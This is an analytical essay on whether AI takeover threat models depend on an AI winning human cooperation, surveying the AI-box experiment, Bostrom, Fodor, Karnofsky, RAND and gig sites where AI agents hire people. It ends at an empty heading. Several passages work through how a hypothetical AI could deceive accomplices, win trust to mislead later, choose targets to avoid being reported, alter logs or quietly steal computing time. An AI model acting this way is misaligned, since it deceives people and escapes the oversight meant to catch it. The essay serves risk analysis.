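# The social-intelligence bottleneck assumption in AI threat models

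## The assumption and the argument it supports

A threat model describes how a harm could happen, including who or what acts, the steps involved and what each step requires. The term comes from computer security, where an engineer defending a bank's network writes down who might attack it, what they want and how they could get in. People who study AI risk use threat models for much larger harms. One of the gravest is takeover, in which AI systems gain power over human society that people cannot take back.

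AI systems run on machines that people own, power and repair, and many takeover stories include a stage where the AI needs people to do something it cannot do itself. In a classic story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for more than two decades, the AI has to find at least one person it can pay, blackmail or fool. The forum post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* includes this step. The social-intelligence bottleneck assumption is the claim that an AI could not cause a catastrophe without people's cooperation, and that its limited power to win cooperation would therefore hold it back. Cooperation here means anything people do, permit or leave undone that a plan relies on, whether or not they know of the plan. A technician who mixes chemicals for an unknown client cooperates, and so does a manager who fails to switch off a server.

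The bottleneck assumption is about whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, not what it would want. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, separates this question from the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend). Someone could think alignment is hopeless and still not worry about a takeover, because they believe a hostile AI would never find enough helpers.

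### The three premises

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI needs people's cooperation.
2. It can get enough of that cooperation only through social ability, which is skill at predicting and changing what people believe and do.
3. Its social ability is too weak, or people are too resistant, for it to get enough.

So the catastrophe does not happen, or it happens later than it otherwise would.

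Social ability includes several skills that people group together in ordinary speech. Persuasion changes someone's beliefs or choices by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgment, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Bargaining wins cooperation by offering something in exchange.

If a catastrophe requires a certain amount of human cooperation, and getting that much requires strong social ability, then an AI without strong social ability cannot cause the catastrophe. This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. How long the conclusion holds depends on why the AI falls short. If only the models of a given year are weak, later models might still cause the catastrophe. The conclusion would hold for much longer, perhaps permanently, if the weakness reflects a limit on how far anyone can influence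 other people. The argument also depends on how much cooperation is needed, since a plan that needs one laboratory technician requires much less than a plan that needs an army.

People use the argument in two directions. The sceptic asserts all three premises and concludes that takeover stories fail at the point where the AI has to win people over. Some of those who are alarmed accept that an AI would need people, and that it would have to win them by social ability, but expect it to be extremely good at this. For them the same argument marks out the danger: the obstacle is real, and superhuman persuasion would remove it. (Superhuman persuasion means persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders, and the phrase says little until someone names the task.)

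The alarmed version of the argument needs additional premises that the sceptical one does not, because the existing premises only list what a catastrophe requires, and meeting a requirement is not enough to cause one. An AI that could persuade anyone to do anything would still have to aim at a catastrophe, and the rest of its plan would still have to work.

A third group thinks an AI could do without people, or without nearly all of them. If they are right, it matters little how persuasive AI is.

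### From the AI box to Altman's forecast

A well-known early illustration of the alarmed version is Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment. People kept telling him that the makers of an advanced AI could seal it in hardware with a single text channel to its programmers, and release it once they were sure it was safe. He answered that an AI much cleverer than a human would talk its keepers into letting it out. Some replied that they could just say no, so he proposed a role-play. He would play the confined AI, the doubter would play the gatekeeper, and they would type to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't let him out, Yudkowsky would pay. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out.

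After the second game he wrote down a protocol, and its details affect what can be concluded from the game. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to decide to release the AI, so being tricked into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, but must keep talking until the time is up. A single gatekeeper decides, with no committee to consult. Neither side reveals what the other wrote.

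Under these rules, the AI player can't bargain with anything real but is guaranteed a listener, so the game tests only whether talk can persuade the one person able to release the AI. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair. He later reported three more games for larger sums, winning the first and losing the next two. Others have since played the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another Gatekeeper giving in. But a human played the AI in Yudkowsky's games, so they show at most what one person can do to another in a few hours of typing, and the secrecy keeps outsiders from learning how he did it. Yudkowsky also noted in the protocol that a real AI might have an easier job, since where security was lax it could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone.

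The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave social ability a fixed place in the theory of takeover with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Katja Grace lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI seeking control:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
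- social manipulation, for escaping human control, gaining support and steering what people do
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escape
- technology research, for military force, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that only out-argued the best living debater would not have the superpower of social manipulation. He also allowed that skills might arrive unevenly, and that an AI strong in AI research could use that strength to build the social skills it lacked. In his sketch of a takeover, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, escaping human control if necessary, and finally acts openly.

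*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a diagram of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes a premise called "Superpower", that the AI has the cognitive and physical means to take control of any resource on earth, including human beings. The sceptic's argument is against this premise. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed it on different grounds in a review that Grace quotes, doubting that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had likened the gap between a supercomputer and a man to that between a man and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

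The idea reached a much wider public in October 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. The post was covered in the news media, including by Lee (2023) in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. If Altman is right, an AI could be able to recruit people before its other abilities are good enough for it to manage without them. His forecast is hard to check because he named no task and no date. In October 2026 Elon Musk went further and predicted that persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, winning them over at the first attempt, and that he might be one of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, discusses the two posts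 together and describes the more dramatic worry behind them, that an AI could convince people to act for it before it can act in the world on its own.

### The sceptical use

James Fodor's criticism of AI takeover arguments is an example of the sceptical use. In 2022 he criticised how effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good) discuss AI takeover, focusing on essays by Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. He argued that they skip practical questions, including how fast scientific research can proceed, how hard it is to build new weapons, and how well an AI could manipulate large groups of people.

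Fodor's writing contains all three premises, though he did not number them. He argued that an AI would need people because machines as versatile and dexterous as the human body did not seem likely soon, which is why the essays have their AIs recruit human helpers. He granted that some would say an AI could simply bribe or threaten those helpers. He replied that successful leaders have not ruled mainly by bribes and threats, that governments can freeze an AI's money, and that an AI with its own territory would face blockade and sanctions. The AI would therefore have to win people over. He argued that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler did this through presence, oratory and personal accomplishment more than through intellect, and that it is much less clear how an AI could inspire such loyalty by text or video. A human front man would help, but the AI would then depend on him.

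Fodor also asked where an AI would get social skills. People learn them over years of contact with other people, and many clever, wealthy people never learn much of them. Fodor saw no obvious reason why anyone would build them into an AI, and doubted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, suited the task. Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could build its own social skills is a possible reply, but it comes with no evidence that an AI could do so.

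Fodor's conclusion is more modest than the one the three premises would support. He said that none of these problems was necessarily insurmountable. He objected to writers who define an advanced AI as having great social skill and then build a takeover story on that definition. His version of premise 3 is closer to "nobody has shown that the AI's social ability would be strong enough", which implies only that nobody has shown the takeover would work. He also thought that people hired online could not build a nanofactory from nothing in a few months, however advanced the AI directing them, so his doubts about weapons don't depend on the AI's ability to persuade.

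In a more recent sceptical paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a firmer prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve at this. The condition about self-interest is important because some earlier tests of AI persuasion did not meet it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in some tests participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. They add that AI will be much easier to control if the concern about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded.

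### Doing without people

Karnofsky, whom Fodor criticizes, thinks the danger comes from AI's numbers and resources, and depends little on charm and not on superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes an AI that can do only roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

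His AIs still recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. But they can also exploit security holes in the servers they run on, fake honest work, or use drones and military equipment that people have already put in their charge. So he only partly rejects the first premise. His scenario challenges the second at least as much, because the companies in it run millions of copies for profit, and so cooperate in the wide sense of the word without any AI having to persuade them.

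Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) address the need for people more directly in *AI-enabled coups*, which is mainly about humans who use AI to seize power. They observe that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could remove that constraint by replacing all of these people with systems loyal to one person. A human leader would remain, but a coup would no longer need the many ordinary participants whose refusal can stop it. Davidson regards the threat models for such coups and for AI takeover as closely similar, and if AI systems can replace these people for a human usurper, it is hard to see why they could not do so for an AI.

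### What would count as evidence

A single complete plan, with every step checked, that relies on nothing people do or permit would be enough to refute premise 1, the claim that an AI needs people. Supporting the premise is slower, because it requires going through the possible catastrophes and looking in each for steps that machines cannot perform, as the research organisation RAND has done for human extinction. Whether the premise holds may depend on the catastrophe. An AI trying to rule would have to keep the power stations running afterwards, while one trying only to destroy would not. The premise could also become false over time if robots improve or machines are given more authority.

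The test of premise 2 is whether people give the help a plan needs without anyone using social skill on them. An AI that can get a laboratory's help by paying the list price needs only money and an account, which counts against the premise. So does a company handing over control of its systems because this is cheaper, or a manager following an AI adviser out of habit. The premise would be supported by cases where these routes lead to someone who asks questions, such as a supplier who wants to know what an order is for, and the plan can proceed only if the answer is convincing.

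Premise 3 makes two claims, one about the AI's ability and one about people's resistance, and they need different evidence. Comparisons with skilled people on a stated task show the AI's ability. Tadepalli describes a June 2026 contest in which AI models changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, which counts against the idea that AI is a weak persuader. How relevant this result is to recruiting accomplices (people who help an AI's plan, knowingly or not) depends on whether the advantage carries over to acts that require some sacrifice. People's resistance shows outside the laboratory, where they can walk away or ask a friend. In that setting, Tadepalli finds almost no sign of AI changing minds in elections or on social media.

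Neither kind of result is conclusive without an estimate of how much cooperation the plan requires. An AI that fails to persuade 999 of every thousand people could not win mass political support, but it might still recruit the one laboratory technician it needs, provided that none of the 999 reports it first.

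## Ways of getting people's cooperation, and how much a plan needs

An AI could get a laboratory technician to run an unscheduled batch by convincing him the work is worthwhile, lying about who ordered it, paying him, or threatening to tell his employer about an old mistake. He might also run it because the scheduling software recommends it and its recommendations are nearly always right. Each method gets the AI the same batch, but the methods have different requirements and risks. For example, a technician who discovers a lie may call the police, while one who was paid a fair price may never think about the job again.

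### What separates the means of influence

Manipulation, unlike persuasion, gets around a person's judgment, but philosophers don't agree on exactly when someone has done that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, often because the influence is hidden. Others think it tricks people into a faulty belief, emotion or reason, and a third group thinks it is pressure that falls short of coercion. Each idea misses some cases. For example, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and tricks nobody, yet many people would call nagging manipulative. In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed a definition that covers both trickery and pressure, in which a manipulator either deceives someone or plays on their supposed weakness. This definition is close to the idea of getting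 around someone's judgment.

Even a good definition leaves some cases unclear. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. They think the line between persuasion and manipulation is important in theory but hard to maintain in practice. The distinction can still help predict how long an accomplice will keep cooperating. Someone who has examined the reasons for helping should still be convinced after a night's sleep and a talk with a friend, but someone who agreed because of a trick or a bad mood may not be.

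Researchers also define "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits it to influence through reasons people can inspect, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar line. El-Sayed and colleagues count manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines it more broadly still, to include building relationships and discovering new ideologies. A result about "AI persuasion" can therefore include a good deal of manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on people in Britain, the United States and India, and measured how much their beliefs and choices changed. They called this measure "persuasive efficacy" because either persuasion or manipulation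 could have caused the change. They also found that a model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success, so it would be a mistake to treat manipulation as a stronger form of persuasion.

Deception is the kind of manipulation that works through a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something that you know or believe to be false. This doesn't require a false statement. When Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", the sentence could be true because it was in the present tense, but listeners concluded that there had never been one. Staying silent or wearing a police uniform can also deceive. A lie or other attempt to deceive counts as deception only if someone comes to believe something false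 as a result.

The word "intentionally" is hard to apply to an AI, because people disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds difficulties in including intent in a definition of AI manipulation, and further difficulties with incentives, covertness and harm. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a definition from Park and colleagues that avoids the problem. It counts an AI's behavior as deception when the AI regularly causes people to believe false things while working towards some goal besides truth. This definition is enough for a threat model, because a technician with a false belief about the batch will run it whether or not the AI intended him to have that belief.

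Bargaining can change what a person gets for helping without changing their beliefs about the plan. Coercion uses force, or a threat to make them worse off if they refuse. Kiener, in *Coercion*, points out that whether someone would be worse off depends on what one compares with, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called the baseline. Suppose an AI that runs a firm's payroll tells a worker that his wages will arrive on time if he skips a safety check. The firm owes him the wages anyway, so this looks like a threat. But if the firm has always paid late, he is being promised something better than usual, which begins to look like an offer. When what a person is owed differs from what usually happens, Nozick takes whichever of the two the person prefers as the baseline. The worker would rather just have his wages on time, so he is facing a threat.

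Some philosophers think even a real offer can coerce. Joel Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Disputes like this matter most for deciding whom to blame and whether someone really consented. For a takeover plan, the practical difference between bargaining and coercion is what the AI must already have. It needs money or something else people want in order to bargain, and power over something they can't bear to lose, such as a secret, in order to coerce.

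When a person defers to an adviser, the adviser only has to answer the question. The person follows the recommendation without checking the reasons because the adviser is usually right. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses a strong form of deference called AI preemptionism, on which users should replace their own reasons with a reliable system's verdict instead of weighing the two together. A system with a good record would not need clever arguments to persuade a user who defers like this, so some people expect trust earned by competence to replace persuasion.

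### A flood of facts, a paid errand and a trusted adviser

Suppose a fundraiser tells a listener forty true facts in five minutes. Each fact is open to inspection, so this technically meets the definition of persuasion, but nobody can inspect forty facts in that time. If the listener gives up and takes the number of facts as a sign that the charity must be good, the fundraiser has bypassed their judgment. One could test this by giving the listener the same facts on paper and waiting a day. If the donation stays the same, the facts persuaded them, but if it disappears, presenting so many facts at once was manipulative. And if the fundraiser chose the facts to suggest something false, such as that all the money goes to children when half goes on offices, this was deception even though every fact was true.

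The example is close to what chatbots do. Simon describes a large British study in which models that included more facts in their answers were better at changing people's views. That result alone doesn't show whether participants weighed the facts or gave in because there were so many.

Suppose an AI pays a stranger $25 to collect a parcel and leave it at an address, and hides what the parcel is for. The payment is bargaining. Whether the AI also deceives him depends on what he believes. Couriers rarely ask why a customer wants something moved, and a courier with no opinion about the purpose has no false belief about it. The AI does deceive him if he asks and it falsely says the parcel is a birthday present, or if it arranges the job so that he will take the parcel for an ordinary delivery. Either way, he has agreed only to the errand, not to the plan it serves.

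AI agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines 303 public job postings on the site, about a third of which arrived through channels meant for software. Nearly every posting was labeled "human", including all those from the software channels. Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose. The median price was $25 per worker, and the median posting drew 29 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar can't say how many of the jobs came from an AI acting alone, since a person can use the same channels. But the number of applications suggests that finding someone to do a small job for an unseen client doesn't take great skill at persuasion. Some of the jobs were dubious, including some that offered pay for help creating fake accounts.

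The last case is an adviser who is right 99 times and misleads the client on the hundredth. The deception works because the client has benefited from following the first 99 recommendations and has stopped checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each good recommendation saves a firm $1,000 and the bad one costs it $10 million. The adviser is right 99% of the time, but the firm has a net loss of more than $9.9 million. Honest mistakes will usually be on small matters, because most matters are small, whereas an adviser who misleads on purpose can wait for an important decision.

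If the adviser gave good advice the first 99 times so that it would be believed later, it was manipulating the client from the start, even though every answer was true and useful. Checking those answers would not reveal this. An adviser can also get people to defer to it through plain manipulation, for example by making someone doubt her own judgment until she relies on its advice. The *Ethics of Manipulation* entry lists this tactic, commonly called gaslighting, among its examples.

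### What people contribute, and what they know

People can help actively, as when the technician runs the batch, or by giving permission, as when a manager lets an AI agent make payments without asking. They can also help by failing to object, as when an engineer sees something odd in a log and doesn't report it.

Failing to object is probably the easiest kind of cooperation to get from any one person, but the AI may need it from everybody. One person can then make the plan fail, whereas a plan that needs one technician's help can go ahead after a hundred refusals, so long as nobody raises the alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 people could each notice a problem and stop the plan, and that each has only a 5% chance of doing so. If the chances are independent, the plan gets past all 30 about 21% of the time. Adding more people, even inattentive ones, makes the plan less likely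 to succeed, unless they all rely on one another to look.

People also differ in how much they know. A knowing accomplice understands the aim, an unwitting one doesn't know there is a plan, and many people would fall in between, such as a clerk who knows he is breaking a rule but thinks he is helping a customer avoid tax. An AI that wants knowing help has to give someone a reason to take part in a catastrophe, which is hard. Unwitting help requires only a task that looks harmless and either payment or a plausible story. But unwitting helpers won't cover for a plan they have never heard of or improvise when it goes wrong, and they may talk about the task because they don't know it is a secret.

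The last difference is whether a plan needs a single act or years of loyalty. A delivery takes an hour, but a general who keeps an army in line for an AI must keep choosing to do so despite doubts, better offers and changes in his own life. Fodor's examples of Napoleon and Genghis Khan involve this kind of loyalty, so his doubts about winning it by text or video are weak evidence about whether an AI could buy a delivery.

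Small groups can probably keep a secret for years. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how conspiracies are exposed by their own members. In the model, each person who knows the secret has a small chance of revealing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and a single leak exposes the conspiracy. Grimes estimated that chance from three secrets that did come out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and bad forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to about 1 in 4,000 per person per year. At the lowest rate, more than 1,200 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% chance of a leak. Even at the highest rate, five people would have about a 1.2% chance of a leak in that time.

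These estimates are rough. Grimes used only conspiracies that failed, which may make people seem more likely to leak than they are, and counted whole workforces as knowing the secret, which makes them seem less likely to. The people were also government staff with careers to protect, so strangers recruited online may well talk more. But his conclusion that secrecy comes mainly from keeping the numbers low fits the arithmetic, and only people who know about the deception count towards the number. So for a plan with a handful of accomplices, the main risk of exposure may come from finding them.

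### What "at scale" can mean

People who worry about AI persuasion often say it would happen "at scale". They may mean a small shift in millions of people, or a large change in a few people picked out of millions. An AI that talks to everyone could do either, but they would be useful for different plans.

If an AI talks to 10,000 people and moves their views by an average of one point on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a comparison group, everyone may have moved by one point, or 100 people may have moved from one end of the scale to the other while the remaining 9,900 did not move at all. Moving everyone by one point could matter in a close election, but it would produce no accomplices, because nobody would run an illegal batch after so small a change. Recruiting depends only on how many people move very far, and an average can hide that number. How much the effect actually varies between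 people has to be measured.

Different kinds of influence have different dangers and costs. Akbulut and colleagues studied low-level harms partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI campaigning costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people. The median job on RentAHuman paid $25. Hiring a stranger to run an errand may therefore cost less than changing one person's vote, though the two are not directly comparable.

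### The arithmetic of recruiting

Suppose a plan needs five accomplices, and that 1 in 2,000 of the people the AI approaches agrees to help, while 1 in 500 reports the approach. These numbers are invented for illustration. The AI would need to approach about 10,000 people to get its five accomplices, and about 20 of those people would report it.

What is the chance that nobody reports it? Call the chance that any one person reports r, and the number of approaches n. Each person stays quiet with probability 1 − r. If people decide independently, the chance that all of them stay quiet is

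(1 − r)^n

With r at 1 in 500 and n at 10,000, the chance of no report is about 2 in a billion. If the AI were much better at choosing whom to ask, so that 1 in 20 agreed, a hundred approaches would be enough, and the chance of no report would rise to about 82%. The table also shows two other changes for comparison.

| | Who agrees | Who reports | Approaches | Expected reports | Chance of no report |
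|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| Twice as persuasive | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 5,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Good choice of targets | 1 in 20 | 1 in 500 | 100 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Approach rarely reported | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

The plan's success depends on how many reports the AI can expect for each accomplice it gains. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness with everyone greatly improves its chances in relative terms, but someone will still almost certainly report it. The plan becomes workable if the AI chooses the right people, or if it uses an approach that hardly anyone thinks worth reporting, even though 1,999 of every 2,000 people still turn that approach down. An AI could lower that ratio of reports to accomplices by becoming a hundred times more persuasive, but it could also do so by posting a dull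 job on a website where strangers offer such jobs every day.

The figure of 2 in a billion assumes that the AI makes all 10,000 approaches. An AI that asked people one at a time and stopped as soon as it had five accomplices could finish before anyone reported it. In the starting case, reports are four times as common as agreements, so each new accomplice has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before the first report. The chance of getting five in a row is 1 in 3,125, which is far better than 2 in a billion but still poor for a plan that gets one try. With well-chosen targets, the chance stays at about 82%.

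Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong, and the true chance of silence could be higher or lower than the formula gives. Suppose the AI uses one cover story for everyone, with a 50% chance that the story is so good nobody reports it and a 50% chance that 1 in 250 people do. The average is still 1 in 500, but the chance of silence over 10,000 approaches is now about a half, because it depends almost entirely on whether that one story is good. But people who never call the police may still warn their friends, and then each approach makes the next one riskier. The formula also assumes that one report ends the plan, when someone would still have to read the report, believe it and find out where the message came from.

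Criminals have long known that it matters whom they target. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley argues that the scammers' implausible story helps them because it puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so they spend time only on people who are likely to pay. They could easily write a more convincing email, but it would attract replies from people who later see through it. Herley also shows that if good targets become ten times rarer, a scammer may find only a thousandth as many victims.

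An AI would be less limited by time than the scammer, so it could talk to many people who never help it, but any of them might report it. Herley points out that when good targets are very rare, an attacker has to pick them out accurately to succeed, and can only learn to do that by first finding a lot of them. This would be a worse problem for an AI than for the scammer, because an AI recruiting from scratch would have to make thousands of risky approaches just for practice. It could avoid most of the risk if it already talked to large numbers of people about their work, money and troubles, and could learn from those conversations whom to ask.

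## Whether an AI would need people at all

An AI model does nothing until someone runs it on chips, which need electricity and cooling. People made those chips, and other people replace the ones that fail, fix the cooling pumps and keep the power station going. This paid work counts as cooperation, so premise 1 is true of current systems. But this dependence gives the sceptic's argument little support, because people already do the work as part of their jobs. The need for cooperation would stop a takeover only if the AI needed help that people would not routinely give.

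### What keeps an AI running

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how much AI depends on people. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI as one whose mines, factories, power plants and robots would let it keep growing even if every human died. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Neither has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to.

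Much of what these people contribute is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. The work also happens in many places. If chipmaking needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the work that machines can't.

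### RAND's extinction study

RAND considered an AI's dependence on people in a May 2025 study of human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

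They examined three scenarios. In the first, an AI launches all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. This would be catastrophic, but some people would probably survive because humans are so numerous and spread out. In the second, the AI releases engineered pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could be close to 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

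The third scenario is malicious geoengineering, in which an AI arranges the secret manufacture of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat", although the team found it unclear how an AI would help cause it.

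In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing. Even an AI that only wants to destroy would need the last one, because it would have to outlast its first attack to kill the survivors. In the pathogen scenario, the team expects the infrastructure that AI runs on to shut down as its operators die.

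The third requirement applies the bottleneck assumption to extinction, and it fits awkwardly with the fourth. An AI whose machines could mine ore and repair power stations could presumably have them run a chemical plant too. It would then need little human help, and would only need people not to notice what it was doing. Both requirements apply in full only to an AI that needs people at first and can manage without them later.

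A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that RAND looked at the wrong step, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people out of a population of 9 million, or about 0.01%. The reply argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and "over any timespan". A comment defending the post goes further, saying the AI would not need to hurry because it could have billions of years.

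The reply is right that control is an easier target than extinction, and an AI already in control could wait for the robots it needed to meet RAND's fourth requirement. But Rotterdam is a poor example of doing without people. The German bombers had crews, and the occupation that followed relied on Dutch officials who stayed in their jobs. The example does show that frightened people will cooperate with someone who has not persuaded them of anything, which is a problem for premise 2. The post also says little about how an AI would become able to threaten people as the German air force did, and one reader asked in the comments for a concrete strategy.

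Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists routes by which an AI might gain power, including hacking, making many copies of itself, acquiring money, and hiring or manipulating people. Most of these do not require persuading anyone, so the question is how much power an AI could gain through each in practice.

### Hired help

An AI with money could hire people who don't like or trust it. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests it could get the money by hacking banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. Karnofsky suggests trading on financial markets, which is slower but involves no theft for the police to investigate. Fodor objects that governments can freeze an AI's money, but they would first have to find out whose money it is.

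Many people seem willing to do the work, but there are far fewer jobs. RentAHuman, the website where AI agents can hire people, advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected every listing that searches of RentAHuman and a rival site returned on May 31, 2026. All but one of the 981 listings came from RentAHuman, and a third site had no jobs. Removing advertisements and other listings that offered no work left 779, of which 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots. More than half of the 779 were already marked as cancelled.

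Workers have found it hard to get paid, too. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on one site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Mehta and Deshkumar tried one job themselves, which was to follow an Instagram page and send a screenshot as proof, and were never paid. Of the 37 jobs in their sample marked as completed, 35 listed no worker as having filled them. So although many people apply, these sites are weak evidence that AI agents are getting much done through them. A well-funded AI wouldn't need the sites anyway, since it could pose as an ordinary customer and hire a courier firm.

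An AI that hires someone remotely also has to find out whether they did the job. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of the listings asked for photographs and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. Listings from accounts labelled as agents or bots were more likely than the rest to ask for physical work, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%), but those listings came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis. Checking could also expose a secret plan, because an investigator could later find the photographs and location records.

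RentAHuman lacked even basic screening of jobs when Mehta and Deshkumar studied it in February 2026. They wrote seven simple rules, which flagged 52 of 303 listings with one false alarm. The rules targeted visible abuse, such as paying people to open fake accounts. A request to carry a box across town contains very little that a filter could flag.

AI agents have also hired regular staff. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired people, then made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. People will evidently accept an AI as a boss, but Luna relied on a human-run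 company for its money, its lease and the legal employment of its staff. An AI acting in secret would need a front company, a stolen identity or a human partner to obtain these.

### Hacking

Hacking can let an AI bypass people whose permission it would otherwise need. An AI that breaks into a payments system doesn't have to persuade the manager who approves payments, and one that alters its own logs doesn't have to rely on an engineer missing what they recorded. It could also take over machines that already run on software, such as drones. But hacking can't accomplish physical work that no machine does yet. An intruder in a power station's control system may be able to stop a turbine, but fitting a new bearing still takes a person.

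Karnofsky's argument in his 2022 essay relied heavily on hacking. By July 2025 he had joined the AI company Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he was not very worried about cyberattacks causing a catastrophe by themselves. He thought attacks might become more frequent but that no single one was likely to be disastrous. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, did much less damage once automatic updates became common. The big exception was a year when someone leaked powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. AI might discover more tools like those, but defenders could use the same AI to find and fix the flaws first. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that electricity grid operators might be slow to do this.

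This is somewhat reassuring about attacks meant to cause damage, but it is less relevant to a takeover plan, in which an AI might break in only to copy itself or divert some money. A successful, quiet theft of computing time may never be noticed, whereas an attack that blacks out a city prompts a search for the cause.

### Robots and automated factories

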